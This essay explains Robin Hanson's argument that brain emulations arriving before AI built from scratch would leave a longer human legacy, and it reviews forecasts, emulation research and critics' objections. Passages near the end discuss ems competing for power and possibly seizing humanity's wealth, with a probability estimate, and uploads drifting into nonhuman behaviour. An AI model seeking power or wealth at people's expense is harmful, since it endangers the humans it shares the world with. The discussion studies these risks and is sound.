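# Robin Hanson's Argument That Brain Emulations Would Leave a Longer Human Legacy Than AI Built from Scratch

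## Brain emulations, AI built from scratch, and where the argument comes from

A brain emulation, or em, is a hypothetical computer model of a particular human brain, accurate enough to respond to the world very nearly as that person would. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who spent nine years as an AI researcher, has written about the idea since the 1990s. In late 2016, he asked whether it matters to people today which kind of machine comes first, if machines will one day do nearly all work. He argued in the blog post *Ems Give Longer Human Legacy* (2016) that anyone who wants the distant future to hold more things like typical humans, and for longer, should prefer ems to arrive before other software displaces most people from their jobs.

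Hanson addresses people who already have that wish. He argues that with ems, later minds and societies would carry over more features of today's people, culture and institutions (their legacy) than with AI built from scratch. He does not argue that ems would be safer than other AI, or that a world of ems would be the best one available. In the book chapter that expands the post, *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth* (2016), he grants that his picture of the early em world is "disturbing and alien to many".

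Ordinary people would lose their jobs whether brain emulations or AI built from scratch came first. Hanson expects machines to become better than humans at almost all tasks eventually, though perhaps only after centuries. Machines would then do most of the work and make most of the decisions that require a detailed understanding of context, while humans might still set broad policy. People would have to live on assets such as stock, patents and real estate, and those without enough assets, insurance or charity could starve. The world economy, which now doubles about every fifteen years, might double every month. Hanson expects roughly that rate of growth with or without emulations, so his comparison depends on what sort of mind takes over the work and how much of the present world is preserved.

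### Copying a brain and designing a mind

Making an em would require brain scans with enough spatial and chemical detail to record a brain's cells and their connections, a model of how each type of brain cell processes signals, and computers cheap enough to run the emulation. In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, an interview for Scientific American's blog network, Hanson told the science journalist John Horgan that none of these three technologies was good enough yet.

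Hanson (1994) had described how to make an em two decades earlier in *If Uploads Come First*, which used the older word "upload". He treated the brain as a very large collection of small units, which might be synapses, cells or clusters of cells. Each unit has a limited set of internal states and a limited number of ways to affect its neighbours. Researchers would study the units until they could predict how each one's state changes with the signals it receives. They would then take one brain apart, record every unit, its state and its connections, and load this record into a computer, which would calculate each unit's response and pass the signals along. If the unit models are good enough, the emulation should speak and act as the original person would, though it will not reproduce every detail.

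Hanson thinks that good enough models exist because ordinary physics and biochemistry are finite and local, and because brain states are stable against small disturbances. He concedes that such models may be hard to find. He also expects the first attempts to go wrong. For example, a model that missed the hormonal regulation of emotion would probably go mad.

An em can be built without understanding how thought works. Hanson compares the process to moving an old program onto a new computer. A programmer can watch the old program run, guess how it works, and write a new one that behaves the same way. Or the programmer can write an emulator, which makes the new machine behave like the old one so that the old program runs unchanged. Writing the emulator requires understanding the old machine but not the program. An em applies the second approach to a brain, treating its cells and their signals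 as the old machine.

When Horgan objected that scientists cannot explain brains, Hanson replied that explanation comes in degrees. He said engineers have already built working replacements for several organs that exchange signals with the brain, and that building an em requires knowing only how each type of cell handles signals, not why the whole arrangement works. This approach avoids the hard problem of understanding intelligence, but measuring and modelling a brain in very fine detail is also hard.

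AI built from scratch is AI that is not a copy of a scanned brain. Hanson calls it "ordinary software" in the post and "traditional robots" in the chapter. In a research proposal on how AI might first reach human level, he distinguished brain emulation from two other routes, a steady accumulation of software tools and a dramatic breakthrough in the design of minds. Both of these count as AI built from scratch, but in the legacy argument he mainly compares emulations with what steady accumulation would produce, the kind of machines engineers have been making for decades. A system that learns from human writing also counts as AI built from scratch, because nobody scanned a brain to make it.

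Hanson told Horgan that programmers can write a program's goals into it explicitly, whereas ems get theirs from "the spaghetti code that evolution gave humans" and so have mostly the human range of desires, including those that no longer serve a purpose. In the chapter, he describes ems as remembering a past and anticipating a future, as proud or ashamed, eager or tired, with friends, lovers and bosses. Their psychology may differ from the human average but usually stays near the range of human variation. He consistently defines ems by their behaviour. In 1994 he acknowledged doubt about whether an em would feel anything, and noted that it would have to act as if it did, since it must act like the original brain.

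### The em world

The fullest account of what would follow is *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016). Hanson assumes that ems are cheap and applies standard results from economics and other sciences, usually supposing competitive markets and light regulation. Only a few of his conclusions bear on legacy, and most of those come from ems being easy to copy.

In an example from the 1994 essay, a contract lawyer has become an em, and somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. She may well agree if the copy could earn enough for a life that she considers worth living. The same reasoning applies to each further copy, and each new lawyer lowers the wage a little. Copying stops when the wage for contract lawyers reaches roughly the lowest that any one such em will accept. By then a large share of all contract lawyers are copies of her. The outcome would hardly change if most em lawyers refused to copy themselves,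 because a few willing ones are enough.

In Hanson's account, the em population grows toward trillions, and most ems descend from fewer than a thousand very smart, conscientious and productive people. Almost all wages settle within about a factor of four of the cost of renting an em's hardware and utilities, which is what he means by near-subsistence pay. The economy doubles every month or faster, mainly because factories can make workers as quickly as equipment. Ordinary humans mostly live comfortably in retirement on their investments in the em economy.

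Em minds stay close to human ones at first because nobody, including the ems themselves, understands brains well enough to make more than a limited set of useful tweaks. Ems are not average people, though. Hanson compares them with today's billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists, and expects them to work perhaps twelve hours of each subjective day. When he writes of a future with "more things like typical humans", he means that em minds are human in kind, unlike software with a quite different design.

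The em era is the period in which ems do most of the work. It would end if AI built from scratch came to outperform ems at nearly all jobs. Hanson is less sure of this than he is that machines will displace humans, because ems can improve in more ways than humans can. He roughly estimates from the pattern of earlier economic eras that the em era would last a year or two of calendar time. That would be much longer for a typical em, which runs about a thousand times faster than a human. Hanson measures how long a legacy lasts in doublings of the world economy rather than in calendar years. If the economy doubled every month, two years would contain 24 doublings, which would take the present economy 360 years.

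### The timing estimate of 2016

This matters in practice only if ems have some chance of coming first. In 1994 Hanson supposed they might, because if AI turned out to be one of the hardest design problems people face, computers as powerful as a brain might exist well before anyone knew how to program them with human-level intelligence. By 2016 he supported this possibility with numbers.

Hanson gathered these estimates through conversations. He recorded the first in a blog post, *AI Progress Estimate* (2012), a week after presenting a paper at a conference on probability methods in AI. He guessed that his own old area had moved 5 to 10% of the way from its abilities twenty years earlier to human-level ability, with no noticeable acceleration. A few colleagues there with twenty years in the field roughly agreed. Over the following years, he asked other experienced researchers the same question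 as he met them, each about a single subfield as people had conceived of it twenty years before.

If a subfield covers 10% of the distance to human-level abilities in 20 years and keeps that pace, it needs 20 ÷ 0.10 = 200 years to cover all of it. At 5%, it needs 20 ÷ 0.05 = 400 years. Both figures count from the start of the 20 years, so someone answering in 2016 would have had 180 to 380 years left to wait. Hanson concluded in the chapter that the median subfield of AI would take two to four centuries to reach human-level abilities.

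Hanson knew that AI researchers usually gave much shorter forecasts, with a median of about thirty years among those who volunteered public estimates and about forty among those who answered surveys. But the thirty-year figure had not changed for more than five decades, and the oldest of those forecasts had already failed. He preferred to rely on what researchers knew best, the recent past of their own specialty. He also pointed to the labour market, where machines had displaced people at a modest and fairly constant rate even while computing power grew by many orders of magnitude. He thought this was because jobs vary enormously in the computing power they require, and he inferred that the slow pace might well continue.

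This was thin evidence. Hanson was asking acquaintances and people he met at meetings, and their answers ranged well outside the 5 to 10% band. Claire Cardie put progress in natural language processing at 20%. Wendy Hall put it at less than 1% in computer-assisted training, and Boi Faltings said that programs for constraint satisfaction problems had passed human level twenty years earlier. Some respondents saw acceleration, but the division assumes there is none. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, later repeated the exercise. In its *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI), Hanson's fifteen or so responses imply a median wait of 372 years from 2020, while a larger 2016 survey of machine learning researchers implies 36.

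Hanson thought the computing, scanning and cell modelling needed for ems would probably all be ready within roughly a century, though the chapter gives no calculation for this. At 5 to 10% per twenty years, AI built from scratch would move another 25 to 50% of the way to human level in a century. That is in line with his expectation in *The Age of Em* that the field would be less than halfway there when ems arrived. There would then be many jobs that only human-like minds could do, and plenty of demand for ems to do them.

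Hanson believed this in 2016, but he did not present the em scenario as certain. "This scenario may not happen," he told Horgan, adding that a future with even a one percent chance deserved a book of its own. The preference he recommends does not depend on the dates. A person can reasonably hope for ems to come first while thinking it unlikely, although the hope is less useful as a guide to action if the chance is very small.

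### Where Hanson made the argument

Hanson made the legacy argument late in his work on brain emulations. His 1994 essay in the magazine *Extropy* already described scanned brains, copying and falling wages. But his main worry about values then was almost the opposite one, that fast and cheap replication could once again make Darwinian evolution a powerful force on human values. *The Age of Em* followed in June 2016, with a revised and longer paperback in June 2018. It describes the em world in detail, concentrating on the period soon after the transition.

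At the end of 2016, Hanson published a blog post and a short book chapter on what ems would mean for people who care about their influence on the far future. The post was up by 15 December, when he added a note linking to the chapter, which he said expands a bit on the post. The chapter fills sixteen pages of *The Next Step: Exponential Life*, a collection that BBVA OpenMind published that December. The shorter post treats human minds and ordinary software as rival frameworks for future intelligence. The chapter adds the timing estimate, a summary of the em world, and a long opening discussion of why people so rarely manage to influence the distant future. Hanson then compares a future in which AI built from scratch replaces humans directly with one in which ems replace humans first and AI built from scratch may later replace the ems.

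## Why Hanson thinks ems would carry more of humanity forward

Hanson begins with a pattern he sees in ordinary software. In *Ems Give Longer Human Legacy*, he imagines an older engineer at Microsoft in 1990 who wants to influence the software of 2016 as much as possible. This engineer should hope that Microsoft keeps its dominance in operating systems, or at least loses it later, because the engineer's work fits Microsoft's frameworks, the shared designs and conventions that programmers build everything else around. If frameworks from Apple or Google spread quickly, other people will redesign more systems from scratch and discard the old choices more often.

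A young engineer with the same ambition should hope for the opposite, because they can move to the new frameworks early and make the choices that later programmers will build on. Someone who isn't an engineer and just wants good software in 2016 has no stake in either side, and should want new frameworks to replace old ones at the best rate.

Hanson then treats human minds, together with all the systems people have adapted to them, as one framework for intelligence, and ordinary software as its rival. In 2016 he judged human minds to be by far the more powerful framework, with the best tools known for both technical and social tasks. But software was improving faster, and it sometimes took over jobs that people almost never took back. A typical human, like the older engineer, has everything invested in the old framework, which ems would move onto new hardware.

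### Why most attempts at influence fade

Hanson also has to show that preserving a framework is a good way to influence the distant future, since people might try many other things. In the chapter, he compares the problem to standing in a river and trying to affect someone miles downstream, where it meets the ocean. Splashing the water, heating it with a torch or dropping in a rock will have no effect the other person could notice, because the river soon returns to its usual course. A dam may work only until it fills and overflows. A strong bottle might survive the rapids, and a new channel might carry the water elsewhere, but neither is easy to arrange.

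He thinks much of society absorbs disturbances in the same way. If someone opens another sandwich shop in a city, a shop may soon close, leaving the same number as before. A big enough push can sometimes tip the world into a different stable arrangement, such as a lasting fashion for sandwiches, but people are rarely near a tipping point and have trouble recognising one. Inventions do accumulate, but an inventor may change the distant future very little if somebody else would soon have found the same thing. Hanson notes in *Long Legacies And Fights In An Uncaring Universe*, another post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that speeding up growth has a large and lasting effect. But it mostly brings about the same future sooner, and he finds that people care more about what kind of future it will be.

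Saving looks more promising in theory. Investment returns have long exceeded economic growth, so a fund that reinvested its returns could gain a growing share of the world's wealth and later spend it on its founder's aims. Few people seem to try this. In *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*, Hanson leans towards the explanation that cultures haven't yet found good general ways to make long-term plans, and don't trust organised groups of people to hold assets for them. A strong world government might also protect what people value today, but there has been little global governance so far.

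Reproduction has a much better record of influencing the distant future. For billions of years, organisms have done this mainly by filling the near future with more organisms like themselves, and for many thousands of years human cultures have done something similar with their practices. Hanson infers that the world resists this kind of influence relatively weakly. He suggests that the more things of one kind a complex world contains, the more everything around them adapts to that kind, which makes more room for similar things later. So the stability that dampens small disturbances also protects whatever is already well established, as human minds are.

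This record is good evidence that copying preserves features that pass reliably from parent to offspring, but weaker evidence that it preserves opinions and causes. A reader of Hanson's posts on long legacies objected that having more descendants helps one side of a future dispute only if the descendants share that side's views. Another comment conceded that fertility may be a poor way to promote a particular viewpoint, but said that it surely influences something. Likewise, if Hanson is right, ems would preserve things that resemble people, but any particular cause might still do poorly among them.

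### How ems would pass on human features

The most direct link is between a person and the ems made by scanning that person's brain. People who are scanned can hope to greatly influence the resulting ems, and their parents and grandparents can hope for a related influence. Hanson compares this to the biological strategy of promoting future creatures that share many of one's details. An em shares far more of these details than a child does, because it starts with the scanned person's memories and habits. But Hanson expects most ems to descend from fewer than a thousand people, so hardly anyone alive today would leave a large legacy this way. Everyone else's legacy would depend on what those few people have in common with the rest of humanity, and on the institutions that ems inherit.

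Ems could at first take over those institutions with little rearrangement, because an em can do a human's job with the same sort of bosses and colleagues. Hanson therefore sees less reason to expect big immediate changes in cities, nations, industries, professions and firms. Work that people do today to shape them could plausibly still matter in the em era. He accepts that AI built from scratch could also fill human positions one at a time and leave much of society in place. But if machines differ enough from people in their costs and abilities, different arrangements may be more efficient. His best guess is that a society of such machines would be organised like today's largest software systems, especially those that many firms share.

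This continuity is relative. The em world Hanson describes soon has trillions of workers packed into a few dense cities, which is very different from the present world. His claim is strongest for the moment when ems arrive, and after that it depends on changes growing out of what was there before.

The lower cost of ems would also keep people designing for human-like minds. At any given quality of software, ems would be cheaper workers than humans, so designers who want efficiency would give fewer tasks to software than if humans were the only alternative. Systems for communication, trade, war and politics would then stay suited to human minds for longer. *How Does Brain Code Differ?* describes the structures in a brain as a kind of code currently stuck in people's heads. With ems, this code would have nearly the same access to artificial hardware as the code that programmers write, and designers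 would choose between them for each role. If AI built from scratch displaced people first, the code in brains would have to compete without that access.

Ems would also affect the design of the software that might eventually replace them. Without ems, engineers would copy whatever they understood about the brain, but they might learn more only after investing so much in other approaches that switching would not be worthwhile. Ems would have a strong reason to study brains earlier, and Hanson expects them to be better at it than humans.

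At first they would mostly look for small changes that made ems more productive in existing jobs and social relations, so minds, jobs and relations would change gradually and together. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson predicts that the most entrenched features of human minds would last longest, meaning those that support social interaction, embody shared standards or are common to most mammals. As ems got better at separating useful parts of a brain, developers of other AI would probably include more components like those parts, because such components would fit easily into an economy that ems already ran.

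Hanson compares human minds to cells, which first evolved to live alone. Evolution later built large animals out of cells instead of replacing them. In *Humans Cells In Multicellular Future Minds?*, he suggests that human minds may also be valuable packages of interdependent systems that evolution took a very long time to refine. A future society might not want to undertake the enormous search needed to find something very different and better.

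In another post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson is more doubtful about how much anyone could learn from looking inside an em. Some critics expect other AI to appear within hours of the first ems, partly because researchers could then inspect brain circuits and experiment on them. Hanson replies that this would probably speed up AI research by much less than a factor of two, since it is very hard to learn to program by inspecting other people's tangled code. His two views are compatible, because a developer might reuse a working part of a brain without understanding it. The easier it is to turn brains into useful software, the more human that software will be, but the sooner it may be good enough to end the em era.

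### How long the legacy lasts, and how much is left

When Hanson says that ems would make the future look like us for "longer", he could mean that human-like minds would keep doing the work through more change, or that more human features would remain after other AI took over. Either claim can be true without the other.

Hanson measures the em era in economic doublings because the economy grows mainly through innovation, so a doubling roughly indicates how much has changed. By that measure, a two-year em era with monthly doublings would match 360 years at today's pace. A typical em would live through about 2,000 subjective years in those two years, which agrees with Hanson's remark in *A Post-Em-Era Hint* that typical ems might experience millennia.

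Replying to the critics who expect a very short em era, Hanson also estimates its length from the progress of AI. He supposes that AI built from scratch needs about three centuries to reach human level, which is twenty doublings of the economy at today's rate. If ems arrive halfway, ten doublings remain, and at one per month they take ten months. But an em economy could also grow by making more ems. If half its growth came from that, the economy would double twice for every doubling's worth of innovation, and the em era would last twenty doublings. He expects a typical em to fit a career of a century or more into each doubling, so even ten doublings would allow a thousand subjective years of cultural change.

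However, human workers would also have ten doublings left if ems never arrived, because AI research would still have half the distance to cover, which would take 150 years at the present rate. On these figures, ems add ten doublings at most, all from making more ems. In calendar time, human-like minds would keep their jobs for a much shorter period with ems than without them. Hanson has a separate reason to expect ems to last longer than human workers would: ems can improve in more ways. But the estimate from AI progress doesn't include that advantage, so it's unclear how much duration the em path adds.

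How much remains at the end is a separate calculation. Hanson gives no formula for it, and the simple model here, with invented figures, only illustrates his reasoning. A is the share of today's human features that survives if AI built from scratch replaces humans directly. On the em path, E is the share that survives the arrival of ems, D is the share of those features that survives change during the em era, and S is the share of the features still left that survives the later switch to other AI. The final share on the em path is E × D × S.

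Suppose that 90% of human features survive the arrival of ems, 80% of those survive the em era, and 60% of the remainder survive the later switch to AI built from scratch. The em path then retains 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 ≈ 43% of human features. If the direct path to such AI would retain 30%, ems leave the larger legacy. But if only 50% survive the em era, the em path retains 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 27%, which is less than the direct path retains.

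| Invented case | E | D | S | Em path | Direct path (A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual change throughout | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| More change during the em era | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| A later switch as destructive as the direct one | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.30 |

In the last case, the switch from ems to other AI destroys as large a share as the direct switch from humans would. Ems then leave less behind for any values of E and D below one, because some features disappear before the switch begins. Hanson's argument therefore works only if S exceeds A by enough to make up for those earlier losses. With E at 0.9 and D at 0.8, S has to exceed about 0.42 to beat a direct path that retains 0.30.

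Hanson expects a high S because he thinks the later switch would be less jarring. By then, software would contain more brain-like parts, and developers would have built it to fit an em society that had grown out of ours. On the direct path, he thinks people would be more likely to replace existing arrangements wholesale.

The model treats minds, institutions and habits as one quantity, though some would surely last longer than others. A also has to include whatever human culture would lose before AI displaced people, since societies change without ems too. Someone who mainly cares about duration might still prefer ems in the second case, because human-like minds would do the work for many more doublings, even though slightly less would remain afterwards.

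### The question about horses

As a historical comparison, a reader of the legacy post on Overcoming Bias asked what lasting influence horses had on transport that would not have occurred if people had gone straight from walking to cars. Another commenter answered that horses' needs were so close to human needs that people didn't change much to accommodate them.

The answer supports one part of Hanson's case. A newcomer that resembles what was there before can fit in without much disruption, which would make E high. But the answer is little evidence about S, which for transport depends on whether cars preserved more of a world built for walking because horses came first. If transport was rebuilt around cars anyway, the horse era delayed the change without reducing it. The comparison also misses an important feature of Hanson's account. Unlike horses, which had no part in designing cars, ems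 would help to design the AI that replaced them and might build parts like their own into it.

### Who has reason to prefer ems

Hanson compares only two paths, ems and ordinary software. One commenter agreed with him if these were the only possibilities, but said they were not. Another asked about external extensions to the mind that are rooted in a person's brain. Even if ems would preserve more of humanity than ordinary software, some other path might preserve more than ems.

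Even between ems and AI built from scratch, the argument favors ems only for people who want things like typical humans to persist. Hanson notes that many young software engineers and their friends seem enthusiastic about software displacing all human workers very soon. They seem to presume that this would give them a larger share of influence over the future.

In the chapter, Hanson says that a society of robots might grow out of the parts of today's economy that depend most on computers, so people who shape those parts now could have a lasting effect. For example, someone who wants that society to have decentralised security could promote mechanisms for it today. By Hanson's reasoning, an engineer who can do this, and who cares more about having a lasting effect than about the survival of human-like minds, has good reason to hope that ordinary software wins.

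## Would ems arrive first, and would they stay human?

Hanson's case assumes that ems would arrive while people still do most of the work, and that they would continue to resemble people. In 2016 he could support the timing with his estimate that AI built from scratch was centuries away, but that kind of AI is now ahead of brain emulation.

### The order of arrival

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its forecasts sharply earlier in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which is close to the point at which Hanson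 expects people to lose their jobs.

Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR calculated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Less than three months earlier, the chance of so large an effect by November was under 4% in even the most aggressive version of the group's own model. A forecast that changed this much in three months could change again, but it would probably have to be wrong by decades for ems to come first.

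Emulation has also advanced, but from a much earlier stage. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish it from simulation. A simulation matches a brain's outputs by any means, while an emulation produces them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. For example, a language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably invent one. An emulation would recall the memory or report that it had none. Hanson defines ems by their behaviour, but an em that behaved like the original person only in familiar situations would preserve much less of that person in an unfamiliar world.

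Nobody has yet faithfully emulated a whole animal. The table shows how far researchers have got with five species, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Species | Wiring map | Neurons recorded at once | What models reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | About ten complete maps | About half | Basic behaviours |
| Larval zebrafish | Whole brain imaged, tracing unfinished | About 80% of the brain | Some eye movements and responses to visual motion |
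| Fruit fly | Complete | Tens of thousands | Circuits for feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex | About a million, or 1% | Pieces of cortex with partly inferred wiring |
| Human | About one cubic millimetre of cortex, with 104 neurons fully checked | Tiny regions, in patients | Human-scale test runs with simplified neurons |

The fly work shows what a wiring map can and cannot do. Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that the simplest models give every neuron the same electrical properties. They set the strength of each connection by multiplying the number of synapses on the map by a single constant, which researchers fit by trial and error. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems put a model of this general type into a simulated body. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the model's 139,255 neurons make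 the body walk, turn and groom, but the model cannot form a memory.

A more complete map, of a male fly's brain and central nervous system, led to a wave of popular demonstrations in September, including one in which a virtual fly plays a video game. Mineault found that most of the demonstrations he could check did not run a full loop from sensation to movement, and he wrote that "we have not uploaded flies". A wiring map leaves out the exact strength and delay of each synapse and the electrical properties of each neuron. Fly brains are also very similar to one another, and their wiring determines most of what they do, whereas learning shapes far more of a mammal's cortex. So success with flies is weak evidence that researchers could recover what one person has learned.

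A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 essay, estimates that scanning one with electron microscopes would take about 190,000 machine-years and cost on the order of $100 billion. Expansion microscopy, which swells brain tissue in a gel until optical microscopes can resolve its synapses, might reduce this to 16,000 machine-years and $4 billion. People would also have to correct the computer's tracing of each neuron. Experts spent more than 3.5 hours per neuron on a small sample of human cortex. At that rate a whole brain would take about 300 billion hours, though AI is quickly reducing the time needed.

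The effort needed to find the rules by which neurons change is harder to estimate. Scientists understand fairly well how a neuron responds over milliseconds. But learning alters synapses over hours and days, through chemistry that most models leave out. High-resolution scanning destroys the tissue, so researchers cannot use it to follow the same synapses over time. In December 2025 Carboncopies, a group that promotes brain emulation, was still helping to run a contest with a $100,000 grand prize for the first person to decode a non-trivial memory from a static brain map. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation.

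In his 2016 Slate Star Codex review of *The Age of Em*, Scott Alexander doubted that ems would arrive before AI built from scratch and accused Hanson of holding AI and emulation to different standards. Hanson set aside surveys of hundreds of AI researchers in favour of informal conversations, yet accepted "roughly a century" for emulation without asking any neuroscientists. Alexander added that engineers usually build a technology before they understand its biological counterpart. They built cars without imitating muscle and the first aeroplane without flapping wings.

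Alexander also questioned Hanson's view that more funding would speed AI research only a little, because Hanson had relied on a study of government spending and crop productivity. AI now receives hundreds of billions of dollars a year, while emulation probably receives tens of millions. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, his reply on Overcoming Bias, Hanson treated the scenario's likelihood as a side topic he claimed less expertise in, and stressed that Alexander accepted most of his account of what would happen if cheap ems came next. That is a fair defence of the book, but it does not help anyone who wants to act on the legacy argument.

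### If ems arrive second

For someone who wants ems to come first, the only realistic option now is to delay other AI. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* concludes that emulation research is most valuable if a global moratorium on AI lasts long enough for someone to finish an em. Its author puts the chance that ems are useful and such a moratorium exists at about 1%. More funding for emulation would do little by itself, since an extra $100 million before AI reaches human level would bring ems forward by perhaps a third of a month. Lifland and colleagues want a pause in AI development because they fear misaligned AI, but someone who cares about legacy could support the same pause.

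AI built from scratch could also help make ems by taking over the tracing, designing the experiments and improving the models of neurons. But neurons grown for experiments need one to three months to mature, researchers would want to test the whole process on mice, and fixing and staining a human brain takes weeks even with unlimited equipment. The essay puts the total at six months if everything goes right the first time, and more plausibly at over a year.

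If the economy were already doubling every month, a one-year delay would equal 180 years at today's pace by Hanson's measure. The first ems would then enter a society that other machines had reorganised. They could restore some human minds, but not the firms, professions and habits that had disappeared by then.

Ems would also struggle to find work. The same essay estimates that one em would need about 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, mostly to hold the state of its synapses in memory. At $2 per chip per hour, the em would cost $40,000 an hour, compared with perhaps $200 for a senior professional. It could run at most about five times as fast as a person, so the same amount of work would still cost at least forty times as much. The essay also estimates that all the AI chips in existence at the end of 2027 could run only about 5,000 ems.

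Cheaper hardware and simplified models could lower these costs, perhaps greatly, and Hanson's scenario assumes that they will. But AI built from scratch would also get cheaper, and it doesn't have to reproduce a brain. Ems might therefore survive only where somebody wants a particular person, which would preserve much detail about a few people. The larger legacy Hanson describes depends on ems filling most jobs and designing the systems that come next, and they probably wouldn't do either if they arrived after AI built from scratch.

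### What competition would do to em minds

If ems did come first, the legacy would depend on how long they stayed recognisably human. Hanson expects only limited changes early on. In *Critical take on The Age of Em*, on a mailing list, Hanson (2016) compared working out a generic brain from human ones to working out a generic financial system from dozens of decades-old programs without their readable source code.

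Alexander thinks people could change ems drastically without understanding them that well. Hanson himself suggests that ems might suppress their sexuality to save time and attention, and Alexander points out that a high enough dose of an antidepressant can already do this. An employer could apply the equivalent of a stimulant to only one part of an em's brain. Researchers could test each change on thousands of copies and restore any that went mad. Worse, an employer might control an em's reward centre so that the em never wanted to think about anything but its task.

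Hanson predicts little slavery among ems, partly because free workers are more productive and would already accept subsistence wages. Alexander answers that an employer with access to a worker's reward centre has more power than any slave owner. He illustrates a possible end point, the "Ascended Economy", with a battery company. The company replaces its workers, inventor and chief executive with machines, then its shareholders with banks, until it supplies only other companies like itself. The economy keeps growing, but nobody in it wants anything except more production.

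Neither writer has direct evidence, since there are no ems to edit, but psychiatric drugs favour Alexander on one point, because they show that a small technical change can have a large effect on a person. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* notes that antidepressants alter emotional processing and that sleep loss badly impairs memory. An em with slightly wrong learning rules might likewise drift from its original's personality, even if nobody meant to change it. In Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, similarly suggested that different mental hardware might give uploads different emotions, not necessarily as good as ours.

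But drugs also have blunt effects, and ems with damaged judgement, curiosity or cooperation would compete poorly. A commenter on the blog Econlib thought it almost ridiculous to suppose that people who could emulate brains couldn't remove self-awareness and keep the intellect. Hanson replied that nobody knows of a part for self-awareness that could be removed while the rest kept working. His reply is strongest for the first ems and much less reassuring once there are trillions of ems and they have done centuries of subjective research.

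Employers may not even need to edit ems. Bryan Caplan, a fellow economist at George Mason University, asked on the same blog in 2016 why employers wouldn't just copy the most "robot-like" people, meaning humble workaholics with little personal life who serve without complaint. He concluded that if employers treated such people as slaves, at least 90% of Hanson's details would be wrong (Econlib, 2016). Hanson already expects most ems to descend from a tiny number of people, so he needs some reason to think that work would not select for docility. Part of the reason is that many jobs reward initiative and social skill.

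Even the docile people Caplan describes are human, and their copies would remember childhoods and speak human languages. The copies would pass on much of how people think, but less of how people live outside work. Selection is therefore a bigger worry for someone who hopes that families, friendships and idle conversation will last than for someone who hopes that human reasoning will.

### If ems feel nothing

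Baum thinks the biggest risk is that unconscious uploads might replace people, and everything that makes life worth living would disappear. He concedes that there is reason to expect ems to be conscious, because some theories hold that consciousness arises from interactions between parts of the brain, and an emulation might have the same interactions. But the science is unsettled, and he thinks that doubt is a reason not to upload anyone.

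Caplan objected to Hanson's own ratings of possible futures. He had asked Hanson to rate several from 0, the worst, to 10, the best, and published the answers in Econlib (2016). Hanson gave 2 to a future in which humans never develop AI and eventually die out, and 5 to one that reaches the em stage. He would still give the second future 4.9 if biological humans went extinct a year after reaching that stage. Caplan replied that robots wiping out mankind would be the worst thing that ever happened, and that even an infinite population of ems would not make up for it.

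Hanson answered that a loss of 0.1 is a huge harm when the scale covers the whole future of the universe. He also said Caplan's horror made sense only to people who believe that a creature must be made of particular kinds of atoms to be conscious or to matter. This is a good answer to someone who rejects ems merely because they run on computers, but a person can doubt that computation is enough for consciousness without thinking that any special atom is required. And killing everyone now alive would be a horror even if their conscious copies flourished. In Hanson's own scenario, humans live in retirement, so his preference for ems doesn't require accepting that trade.

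Unconscious ems could still leave a legacy in one sense, by keeping human languages, laws and jokes in use for thousands of subjective years. But that legacy would be worth nothing to someone who wants human experiences to continue. Doubt about whether ems would be conscious is therefore a reason to prefer that people carry on as they are. It may also be a reason to prefer ems to AI built from scratch, because an em at least copies the brain, which we know produces experience.

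### Safety on the way to ems and after them

Having a human mind does not make an em safe. *3. Uploading*, an essay on AI and ethics, argues that people who expect uploads to be well-meaning confuse having human desires, as Stalin did, with caring about other people's desires. It also argues that uploading is more dangerous than other AI, because people who could copy and improve themselves would compete for power, and the most ruthless might win.

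Caplan estimated that if each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of seizing humanity's wealth, the risk would reach about 40% in a single calendar year. That requires about a hundred generations, since 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39. At Hanson's typical speed, an em lives about a thousand subjective years in a calendar year, or forty generations of 25 years, which gives a risk of about 18%. The calculation also treats each generation's risk as independent. Hanson is hopeful because ems would share legal and financial systems with humans, and retired ems would fear any precedent for taking retirees' property.

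Caplan expects selection for docility to make ems harmless, which is why he hopes they arrive. But the same selection would weaken the human legacy, because docile workers represent humanity poorly. Ems that kept the full range of human ambition would preserve more of that legacy, but they would also be more dangerous to the humans living alongside them.

Some critics think that even trying to build ems is harmful. They accept that a complete emulation could help a great deal, since it might be both powerful and reasonably humane. But some parts of the brain will be much easier to copy than others, so researchers would have partial emulations, such as a working model of how some circuit learns, long before anyone could emulate a person. AI developers could use these in systems that lack the rest of the human mind. Filling the gaps with machine learning would not solve the problem, because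 the result might behave like a person for half a minute and then drift into nonhuman behavior.

This argument is plausible about the direction of the effect but weaker about its size. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that $100 million for emulation research would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day. Mapping a brain's wiring may also reveal less about how the brain learns than other research would. Baum saw some case for holding back the underlying science, but thought that the many good uses of neuroscience and imaging probably outweigh the risks in the near term. For human legacy, leakage into AI development could even be welcome, since Hanson hopes that later software will contain parts modelled on human brains, though a safety researcher might fear those same parts.

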